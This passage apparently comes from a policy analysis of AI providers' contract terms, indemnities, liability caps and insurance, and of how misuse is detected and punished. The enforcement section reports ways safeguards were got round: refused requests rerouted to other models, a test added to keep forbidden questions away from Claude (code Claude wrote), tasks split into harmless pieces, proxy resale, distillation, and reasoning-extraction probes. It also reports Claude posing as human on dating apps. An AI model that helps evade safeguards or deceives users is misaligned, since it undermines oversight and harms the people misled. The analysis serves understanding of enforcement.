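
The study's warning about power has held up better. Edwards and colleagues feared that private ordering by AI providers would repeat the imbalance between social networks and their users. Social networks eventually faced pressure to explain and review their decisions. Meta, for example, created an Oversight Board whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms discussed here give no outside body a comparable role in approving rule changes.

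### Whether customers can keep providers in check

Defenders of private rule-making can reply that providers don't need a legislature's legitimacy, because nobody has to buy from them. They can add that a provider that writes unreasonable terms or keeps changing them will lose customers, which does sometimes happen. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic put the use of outside agent tools on its paid plans behind a separate credit meter, and OpenAI responded by courting the affected users.

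Those users were subscribers, many of whom could switch to another coding tool in an afternoon. To change models, the recruiting firm would have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and perhaps notify its clients. If two engineers spent six weeks on this at $3,000 each per week, the move would cost $36,000, more than half the firm's annual fee. Using a cloud host with many models would save some of the engineering but none of the testing. EU law now removes some barriers to switching between cloud services, but no law can ensure that a new model ranks people exactly as the old one did.

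The firm might also find similar clauses at its new provider. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and all four providers in the table above can suspend customers and change their terms. ConductAtlas finds a comparable suspension right at 250 of the 343 online platforms it tracks, most of which are unrelated to language models. The firm could avoid these clauses more fully by using open-weight models, at least for work that doesn't need the best model available.

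Even where customers can switch easily, competition encourages providers to please them, and customers may not want the same things as the people their products affect. A recruiting firm might leave Anthropic because the review duty slows its tool, but it is much less likely to leave OpenAI because applicants need more protection. Competition can therefore discourage arbitrary changes to the terms but also encourage providers to loosen their safeguards.

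Large buyers have another option, which is to negotiate. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US General Services Administration approved for federal buyers in April 2026 shows how different the terms can be:

| Subject | OpenAI's 2025 agreement | Version for US federal buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes to the terms | OpenAI alone, usually with 30 days' notice | Both parties must sign |
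| Material reduction in the service | Customer has five business days to choose to leave | Government must consent first |
| Grounds for suspension | Law, any violation, Security Emergency | Law, Security Emergency |
| During a dispute over a breach | No duty to continue the service | OpenAI must keep performing |

This is good evidence that OpenAI can operate without the power to change its terms unilaterally. It kept the right to suspend access in an emergency, the power with the best safety justification, and gave up much of the rest. But this is weaker evidence that customers can get such concessions by bargaining, because OpenAI and its government customers acknowledge in the contract that they modified certain terms because the standard ones were inconsistent with procurement law, which a private company can't invoke.

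Large companies do negotiate their own terms, but these are usually secret. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported a three-year agreement whose terms the companies didn't disclose. A software company that size can presumably insist on stable rules for the length of the deal. The recruiting firm benefits only if the provider extends that concession to everyone. Negotiated terms also don't necessarily make anyone safer. For example, the federal version no longer lists a violation of OpenAI's usage policies, on its own, as a ground for suspension.

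The best argument for letting providers amend their rules without customers' consent is speed. In September 2026, Anthropic described networks of fake news sites in a report. Its policy already banned them, but on 8 October it published a revision that gathered the scattered rules into one section, and the revision was in force by 12 November. A legislature would have needed much longer, and a provider that had to get every customer's signature might never have finished. Rules fixed in 2023 would barely address agents that buy things or robots that move through a warehouse.

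Speed matters less for the other changes in the same revision. A recruiting firm needs time to reorganise how 40 employers review applicants, whereas people who run networks of fake sites don't need time to adapt. Providers could put new prohibitions on malicious use into effect immediately and give lawful businesses six months to meet new duties, as Microsoft does with its copyright safeguards. They could also publish drafts and invite comments from the people the duties are meant to protect. Anthropic already explains its main changes and links to the previous version of its policy, so outsiders can see what changed, but only after it has made the decision.

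## Indemnities and liability caps

Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI can change most terms on its own, but it needs the customer's written consent to materially weaken its indemnity against intellectual property claims over output. An indemnity is a promise to pay for claims that third parties bring against the other side. Customers also indemnify OpenAI, and their indemnity covers far more. Together with a cap on what each party can owe the other, the two indemnities largely determine who pays when an AI product harms someone. They also give customers a financial reason to keep some safety features on, because a customer that turns them off can lose OpenAI's indemnity.

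### What each side promises to pay

Suppose the recruiting firm's tool also writes skills tests, and a test publisher sues the firm because ten of the questions match the publisher's. OpenAI's service terms would require OpenAI to defend the firm and pay any damages. In the main agreement, OpenAI makes a similar promise for claims that the service itself infringes someone's rights. Anthropic's indemnity, which ConductAtlas quotes, covers claims over output and over the data that Anthropic used to train the model.

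Providers began to offer this protection in 2023, when authors, artists and an image library were suing AI developers and corporate buyers feared they would be next. Many vendors apparently still don't offer it. State of AI, an anonymous online compilation, credits the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre with finding in March 2025 that 33% of AI vendors gave an intellectual property indemnity, while 88% capped their own liability. The protection also may not extend to a customer's own customers. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, excludes infringement by output from its indemnity, so it would not cover its customers against such claims even if a model developer had promised to cover IPsoft.

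The firm's promise to OpenAI is much broader. Under the 2025 agreement, the firm must defend OpenAI against any third-party claim related to the firm's application, its content, or a violation of the agreement, and pay what the third party is owed. A claim related to the application is covered even if the firm broke no rule, and the agreement makes no exception for claims that result from a fault in the model.

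The two promises can conflict if the publisher sues OpenAI instead of the firm. The firm may then have to pay, because the ten questions are part of its content. OpenAI's service terms take precedence over the main agreement, but they cover only claims about the customer's own use or distribution of output. An arbitrator would have to decide which promise applies.

Under both promises, the side that pays controls the defence. A firm with a $60,000 contract could therefore choose the lawyers who defend OpenAI in a lawsuit. OpenAI could also hire its own lawyers at its own expense, and the firm would need OpenAI's consent to any settlement that made OpenAI liable or required an admission.

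### How a customer loses OpenAI's protection

OpenAI lists six exclusions in the November 2026 version of its service terms. The recruiting firm could trigger any of them with its skills tests.

| OpenAI does not pay if | Example |
|---|---|
| The firm or an end user knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe | A recruiter pastes in the publisher's test and asks for something close to it |
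| The firm or an end user "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features or restrictions | An engineer turns off a filter because it blocks harmless questions |
| Someone modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere | The firm edits the questions and adds its own scoring system |
| The firm or an end user had no right to use the input or fine-tuning files | The firm trains the model on tests it has no licence for |
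| The claim concerns a trademark used in trade | The test has a name like the publisher's |
| The output came from a third party's content | An outside app connected to the tool supplied the questions |

The exclusion for safety features affects customers' behavior most directly. It applies to a firm that switches off a filter, ignores a warning, or never learned that the filter existed. End users count too, so the firm could lose its protection if one recruiter ignores a warning. The feature must be "relevant", but the clause doesn't list which features are. The clause also doesn't require that the feature would have prevented the infringement, so OpenAI could refuse to pay even if the firm had turned off a filter that would have missed the publisher's questions.

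The exclusion for combined products could be even broader. Customers buy API access to build the output into their own software, so on a literal reading almost all of them combine it with something OpenAI didn't provide. OpenAI's promise about the service itself has a narrower exclusion, which applies only if the claim would not have arisen without the customer's application. An arbitrator might read a similar limit into the output clause, because otherwise the promise to API customers would be nearly worthless, but the firm can't count on that.

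If the firm loses the indemnity, it has no other contractual claim over infringement, because OpenAI makes the indemnities the only remedy for it. ConductAtlas quotes the same rule from the current agreement. OpenAI offers no indemnity for beta services or for its feature that creates synthetic voices from text. The exclusion seems sensible for beta services, since OpenAI hasn't put them through the same security measures and audits as finished ones, and it gives cautious customers a reason to wait.

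### What Microsoft and AWS ask for in return

Microsoft's promise, the Customer Copyright Commitment, has more precise conditions. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what customers of its Azure OpenAI Service must do before Microsoft will defend them. For a tool that writes skills tests, the firm would have to:

- include an instruction to the model not to infringe copyright
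- test whether the tool reproduces other people's content, fix any significant and continuing problem, and keep a report of the results
- turn on a filter that blocks known protected text
- turn on a filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards

The conditions vary by product. A tool that writes code may label protected code instead of blocking it, provided the customer follows the licence cited in the label. An image generator needs only the instruction and the test report. Microsoft's own Copilot assistants are exempt because customers can't change their safety systems.

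Some customers run the text filter in parallel with the model to save time, so a user can see a sentence before the filter has checked it. If the filter later flags that sentence as protected text, Microsoft won't cover it, so customers who want full protection have to give up the faster setup.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it met all the conditions. The customer can at least find out in advance what it has to prove, which it can't do reliably under OpenAI's clause.

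AWS promises to pay any final judgment or settlement over the output of certain AI services, without a cap but with seven exclusions. Several resemble OpenAI's, such as those for trademarks, for customers who should have known the output might infringe, and for customers who failed to enable available filters. AWS is more generous than OpenAI to customers who fine-tune the model, since they lose protection only if the infringement wouldn't have happened without the fine-tuning. But AWS is stricter about claims that arise after the customer receives a notice to stop using the output, and claims where the customer's use of the service breached the agreement, neither of which it covers. It also requires customers to keep enough records to show that they qualify.

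The exclusion for a breach could matter for safety. A firm that neglected the human oversight AWS requires for hiring decisions might also lose its indemnity against copyright claims, even though the oversight is unrelated to copyright. Anthropic's indemnity could have a similar effect, since it covers only use "in accordance with these Terms".

The AWS promise covers only listed services, mainly Amazon's own models and products. In August 2026 Amazon added two agents and its workplace assistant, Amazon Quick, to the list, according to ConductAtlas (2026). AWS treats other companies' models on Bedrock as third-party content and doesn't list Claude, so a firm that runs Claude there has to get any protection from Anthropic. At least one of the seven exclusions, the one for infringing inputs, was still in the AWS terms on 2 October, according to ConductAtlas' *Generative AI indemnification exclusions*.

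### A $60,000 contract and a $2 million claim

Suppose the firm runs its ranking tool on OpenAI's model and has paid OpenAI $60,000 over the past twelve months. The firm discovers that for half a year the tool has ranked applicants too low if they had career gaps. Employers demand $150,000 in refunds, and cancelled contracts cost the firm another $200,000 in profit.

The firm would struggle to recover any of this $350,000. OpenAI sells its services "as is", disclaims any warranty that output will be accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects, and leaves the firm to check the output. Its one useful warranty is that the services will materially conform to their documentation, which is unlikely to include a guarantee of fair rankings. Even if the firm proved a breach, the agreement excludes lost profits and caps OpenAI's total liability at what the firm paid in the twelve months before the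 event. The firm would therefore recover at most $60,000 and bear at least $290,000 itself. If the fault had appeared only three months into the contract, the cap would be the $15,000 paid by then.

Now suppose that rejected applicants sue OpenAI over the tool and win $2 million, and OpenAI spends $400,000 on its defence. The claim relates to the firm's application, so the firm must pay both amounts. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the firm owes the full $2.4 million, or 40 times its annual fee.

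| Claim | OpenAI pays | The firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| The firm claims $350,000 from OpenAI for faulty rankings | $60,000 at most, probably nothing | At least $290,000 |
| Applicants win $2 million from OpenAI over the tool | Nothing, if the firm can pay | $2.4 million, including the defence |
| Applicants win $2 million from the firm | Nothing | $2 million and its own defence |
| The test publisher wins $2 million from the firm | $2 million and the defence, if no exclusion applies | Nothing |

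The firm's indemnity comes from the 2025 agreement, but the rules on the cap are current. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the version in force since January 2026, which lifts the cap in the same three cases: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's payments. ConductAtlas also confirms that this version still caps liability at twelve months' payments and excludes lost profits.

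The cap applies to both parties, and each gives an uncapped indemnity, but the firm's is broader. OpenAI's covers only intellectual property claims, while the firm's covers almost any claim related to its product.

If OpenAI breaches its own security measures, the firm may claim indirect losses that the agreement normally excludes, but the $60,000 cap still applies unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Suppose a leak exposes the records of 100,000 applicants and notifying each one costs $5. The firm would spend $500,000 and recover at most $60,000. OpenAI may likewise claim indirect losses if the firm violates a usage policy or bypasses a safety measure, subject to the same cap.

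There is a reasonable case for the cap. OpenAI can't inspect every customer's business, and one fault in a popular model could affect all its customers at once. Without it, if 1,000 firms each had a $2 million claim, OpenAI would owe $2 billion on contracts worth $60 million a year. It would have to charge far more for access or refuse customers in risky fields. But only OpenAI can repair the model, and a cap of twelve months' fees gives it little contractual reason to do so.

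OpenAI can't escape the cost entirely, because an indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay. If the firm has $500,000 in assets, it will go bankrupt and leave OpenAI with most of the bill. OpenAI therefore has some reason to care about harm that its smaller customers cause, but less reason to care about harm caused by a bank that can pay.

### Whether the indemnity keeps safety features switched on

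Filters slow the product, block some harmless requests and annoy users, so an engineer may be tempted to turn them off. A conditional indemnity gives the customer a financial reason to keep them on. Suppose the firm faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 million copyright claim over its skills tests. The protection is worth about $1,000 a year on average, and probably more to a small firm that one such claim would ruin. If the filter costs the firm $300 a year in wasted staff time, the firm is better off keeping it.

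The arrangement also solves a problem that defeats many other safety rules: the provider can't see what the customer does. Microsoft doesn't have to search for customers who skipped the copyright tests, because a customer that wants to use the commitment has to produce the report itself. A customer that didn't write a report at the time will have trouble inventing one after it is sued.

A condition meant to address copyright sometimes protects against other harm too. Microsoft requires customers to keep a jailbreak filter to preserve their copyright protection, and that filter could stop a user from extracting instructions for a weapon as well as song lyrics.

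This works much less well for risks to job applicants. A ranking consists of names and scores, so it is very unlikely to infringe anyone's copyright. If the firm sells only rankings, an indemnity limited to intellectual property gives it almost no useful protection, and losing that indemnity would hardly matter. A discrimination claim is far more likely, but none of the standard terms discussed here indemnify customers against such claims, or against claims over injuries or security failures that don't involve intellectual property. The firm therefore loses no protection against these claims if it skips the review of its rankings. The wider AWS exclusion for breaches changes little, since it can only remove protection against copyright claims, which the firm hardly needs.

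A company that must itself pay for discrimination has more reason to be careful than one with an indemnity, provided that applicants sue and the company has money. Defenders of the current terms could therefore argue that the firm needs no extra incentive. But applicants who never learn why a tool ranked them low are unlikely to sue, and the firm's liability gives the developer no incentive to correct the model.

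A provider could offer a similar bargain for discrimination. OpenAI might agree to pay up to $1 million for claims caused by the model's treatment of career gaps, provided the firm had tested pairs of matching résumés, kept the results and logged each recruiter's review. OpenAI would probably object that it can't see what employers do with the rankings, but Microsoft has the same problem with copyright and handles it by requiring customers to keep evidence. The protection would cost OpenAI money and raise prices, but it would reward the firm for performing the duties that matter most to applicants.

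### Terms that large customers obtain

The version of OpenAI's agreement for US federal buyers has the word "Reserved" in place of a customer indemnity. A government agency in the firm's position would therefore owe OpenAI nothing for the $2 million claim. The cap on liability also doesn't apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by the seller's negligence.

US law largely forced this concession, because federal agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and so can't agree to an open-ended indemnity. OpenAI also kept its warranty disclaimer, and its own indemnity still covers only intellectual property. But the federal version shows that OpenAI can sell its services without making the customer pay for every claim about an application.

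Private companies usually keep their exceptions secret, but buyers of business software often negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, known as a super-cap, and large AI customers probably do the same. The recruiting firm might do better to ask each employer to cover claims that arise because the employer's recruiters skipped the review. This would give the employers a financial reason to do the review, though a large employer could refuse and demand an indemnity from the firm instead.

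### How insurers treat AI

The firm can also try to insure itself. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that for years many ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago, when they found that standard policies covered data breaches that nobody had priced. They responded by excluding such losses and selling separate cyber insurance.

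Insurers are now doing the first half of this for AI by introducing exclusions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Lyons, one of them removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code, which would include the model behind the recruiting tool.

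This exclusion matters more for a warehouse robot than for the recruiting firm. Companies usually insure against discrimination claims through employment practices policies, and software firms insure against their own mistakes through professional liability (errors and omissions) policies. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies too, and that most businesses haven't checked.

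A think-tank report found that insurers are split on AI, with no clear standard, and that some policies don't address it, which could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally said in an interview that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the new exclusions support her account.

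Even an insurance policy that covers AI might not pay the $2 million claim against OpenAI. Liability policies commonly exclude or limit coverage for debts that a business owes only because of a contract, and the firm would owe this money because it accepted OpenAI's indemnity clause. The firm's insurance could therefore cover a lawsuit against the firm but not the same lawsuit against OpenAI.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they have few past losses from which to calculate a price and AI can repeat one mistake very quickly. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of claims at once instead of a single bad unit. An insurer that covers 500 recruiting firms could face 500 claims if they all relied on the same flawed model.

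Insurers could still reward safeguards against injury and discrimination, which the providers' indemnities don't do. An insurer might charge the firm less if it kept review logs and repeated its résumé tests after every change of model, much as cyber insurers ask about passwords and backups. Some specialised policies exist, such as the cover for AI tools that perform worse than expected, which the start-up Armilla began selling through Lloyd's of London in 2025. An insurer that uses a blanket exclusion gives up this influence, because it refuses cover to careful and careless firms alike.

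For the largest losses, insurance may not be available at any price. In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A customer's indemnity wouldn't help much either, because few customers could pay for a catastrophe. Most of the cost would fall on the people harmed or on the state.

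## How breaches are detected and punished

Anthropic may suspend a customer on suspicion alone, but it first needs a reason to suspect a breach. Providers look for breaches mainly in the traffic that passes through their own models, which doesn't show, for example, how recruiters use a model's ranking of candidates.

### From a classifier to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with a classifier, an automated system that scores prompts and answers for signs of a particular kind of misuse. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can block the exchange, flag the account for investigation, or both. Anthropic tells customers that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, presumably because doctors and security testers have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

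Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes an investigation prompted by a request that a classifier blocked in May 2026. The request was for help with a grant application to study mutations that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes pain, to spread and evade the immune system. Such work could contribute to a vaccine, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic's staff then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

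Staff can investigate an account this way only if the provider has kept some of its earlier traffic, which is why Anthropic wants 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Staff also have to choose which alerts to check. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would produce about 10,100 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of them real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 105 full-time staff. The provider would have to concentrate on accounts with severe or repeated alerts and leave many others unchecked.

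If a reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn the customer, slow or limit its access, or suspend or terminate the account. A banned customer may not return through a new account or someone else's. Anthropic also promises to report to the authorities child sexual abuse material and cases where a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. It makes no such promise for most other harm, though it often shares its findings with governments and other companies.

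Anthropic banned accounts in every operation it describes in the September report, so the report doesn't show how often the company only issues a warning. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail to do so.

### What a provider can't see

Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their traffic. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but someone investigating the account later will find no prompts. The platform for life scientists used a no-retention service to hide its content, and it sent traffic through US servers because its users were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May. The operator was back within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude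 through partners with no-retention access.

The platform's developers also responded to the blocks by rerouting biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. They added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code after the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

A customer can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over small sessions. In another case in the Anthropic report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. Each request looked mundane on its own, but together they showed an effort to get around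 European export controls.

Fraud can be just as hard to recognise from a single conversation. One company ran more than 20 dating apps where Claude played the characters behind about three in four profiles. In two weeks, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to people who thought they were talking to a human and paid to continue. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a chat showed how the company made its money.

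A ban does not stop software that already runs without the provider. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. The agency runs the system on its own premises with a local model, so Anthropic could stop the consultant's design work but not the surveillance.

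Other operations use hosted and local models side by side. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a user who polished reports with ChatGPT about a campaign against critics of the Chinese government. The campaign also relied on locally deployed models. OpenAI could read the reports but not the local models' output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such users may use different models at different stages of their work, which leaves each provider with only part of the evidence.

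### What the threat reports disclose

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These operations differ widely in how the company found them and how much they had achieved by then.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | Daily broadcasts on FM radio |
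| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | No reach beyond one platform |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Its own investigation | At least 8,913 articles, few real readers |
| Commercial tool for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Not disclosed | Pilot stage |
| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Its own investigation | One test firing, apparently a failure |
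| Surveillance system in Mali | Not disclosed | In place and independent of Claude |

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the report through its own work and two through tips. It usually describes its own work as "internal investigations", without saying whether a classifier, a payment record or an analyst's hunch provided the first lead. It often caught these operations early because their organisers used Claude to plan campaigns and write the material before publishing it.

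In the hacking cases, enforcement mostly came after the damage was done. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters collective went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They used another victim's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and breached at least 14 of 42 targets, including political groups. Banning an account afterwards may prevent another theft, but it can't recover the stolen data.

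OpenAI has published similar cases for longer. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Like Anthropic, it grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that posted complaints about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI found little engagement with the posts and no spread beyond the accounts' own activity.

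A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October was far more successful. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian group. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior and seldom to produce campaign content, so OpenAI learned of the operation largely from those reports.

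OpenAI also depends on tips. Its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and concerned a Cambodian group running romance, investment and gambling frauds. Messaging services and social networks see the victims' side of a fraud, while the model provider sees the drafting, so they can find more by sharing evidence.

Google and Microsoft have published less directly about their customers' conduct. In January 2025 Google's threat analysts reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly to speed up familiar tasks. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced the closure of accounts linked to five state-backed groups. Much of Microsoft's later reporting tracks attackers across the internet, whatever tools they use. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described an attack on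 hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic later matched to a Russian group's use of Claude. Microsoft's best-known action against a customer, an Israeli military unit, followed a newspaper investigation.

### What the case counts leave out

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Those could be almost all the accounts misusing Claude this way or a small fraction of them, because nobody counts the ones Anthropic missed. If the figure doubled next year, hackers might be using Claude more, or Anthropic might have improved its classifiers.

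The number of accounts a provider bans is also a poor measure of how many people the bans affect. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, while one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

The published cases aren't representative either. Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel, and all of them fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. None concerns a business that failed to have a qualified person review a ranking or to tell applicants about the AI. Anthropic may have handled such breaches quietly, but the report offers no evidence that the company enforces these duties.

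A provider could estimate how many breaches it misses by hiring outsiders to commit harmless mock violations and counting how many it catches. If testers ran 200 disguised fraud schemes and the provider noticed 60, readers could better interpret its published fraud cases. To check compliance with the review duty, the provider would have to ask a sample of hiring firms for their review logs, since a test through the API couldn't reveal what recruiters do.

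### Resellers and access from blocked countries

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the ban to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A subsidiary in Singapore is barred if its parent is in Beijing, even though its internet address and payment card may look ordinary.

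The simplest way around these rules is a VPN, which makes traffic appear to come from another country. Larger users buy from proxy services, known as transfer stations, which open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards and resell the access, hiding the actual user. Anthropic found one relay that passed on tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One of its customers used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Classifiers didn't block this work, because it focused on weakening the virus.

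Buyers take risks too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly connected customers to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic passwords. Other proxy services record conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data. If the recruiting firm used one of these services to save money, strangers could end up with its applicants' résumés.

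Banning proxy accounts one by one achieves little, so Anthropic looks for shared infrastructure and irregular patterns across accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports an advisory from three US agencies on six companies that spread their requests over developers' own APIs, cloud hosts and resellers. The agencies documented attempts to switch routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

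### Copying a model through its answers

The six companies wanted the answers for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the totals were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it |
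|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they aren't a fair ranking. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but it averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average.

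Distillation leaves traces because it needs so many similar requests. Alibaba added the same instruction to each one, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. One such request could come from a curious student, but thousands of new accounts using the same wording are almost certainly not curious students. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such patterns, but when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to another pool.

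Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. People who had chosen Moonshot's Kimi model received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. These people did not know they were using Claude, so Anthropic's usage policy could hardly have influenced their behaviour.

OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single copying campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Google reported in February 2026 that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose its reasoning.

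Since bans don't stop a company that can buy more accounts, Anthropic has tried to make copying less rewarding. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the Fable models' hacking skills because of their stronger safeguards. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Technical barriers therefore seem to work better than bans here, but they can shift the copying to another provider.

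### How openly providers enforce their rules

In 2023 outsiders knew very little about enforcement. Klyman cites that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led comparison of what leading developers disclose. It found that only three of ten developers disclosed how they enforced their acceptable use policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

The threat reports are a clear improvement on this, at least for serious crime. But the index's average score across all subjects fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release. The 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added new companies, which may explain part of the fall. The average also covers much more than enforcement, so it doesn't show how many developers now give a banned customer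 a reason.

The threat reports describe how Anthropic traced a Russian spy, which is of little use to a hiring firm. The firm would benefit more from knowing how many businesses Anthropic warned over missing human review, how long they had to correct it, and what evidence Anthropic accepted. Without published decisions of this kind, each firm has to guess how strictly Anthropic reads "meaningfully review".

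### Privacy and mistaken bans

Providers can enforce their rules only by monitoring customers, and the September report shows how much their staff can learn this way. Anthropic describes a user analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to track one person, and an engineer whose messages exposed live passwords for several large Chinese companies. Both believed they were using Moonshot's model and had no reason to expect Anthropic's investigators to see their work. Monitoring the recruiting firm would expose its applicants, who never agreed to be monitored and may not know that the firm uses Claude.

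Klyman warns that close monitoring could lead to privacy violations where data protection is inadequate, and could make models refuse more harmless requests. Providers can't entirely avoid the conflict between monitoring and privacy. They must keep some records to recognise an attack spread over 50 sessions, but keeping everything creates a large store of confidential records that a thief or a government may want.

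Innocent customers can also lose access if their keys are stolen. Thieves use stolen AI keys partly because the provider attributes the activity to the keys' owners. The French-speaking activist rotated among stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. If one of those keys had belonged to the recruiting firm, Anthropic might have suspended the firm for attacking a political party.

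Bans by association carry a similar risk. Anthropic linked nine accounts to freelancers in Russia who were designing a swarm of armed drones, although eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning every linked account makes sense if the group could otherwise share the ones left open. But it could also punish an innocent person who shares an office network or a payment card with an offender.

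Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users appeal through an online form, but the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal. Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals. These show how often appeals succeed, but many people with a good case may never appeal, particularly if they don't know why they were banned.

Providers have a reason to keep their explanations short, because detailed ones would help some violators adjust their methods. One AI developer, for example, sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. But that risk doesn't justify leaving the recruiting firm without an explanation. Anthropic could tell a verified business which rule it had apparently broken and on which dates without revealing how the classifier works. It could also let an outside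 reviewer decide appeals from businesses that depend on the service.

### A safe harbour for researchers

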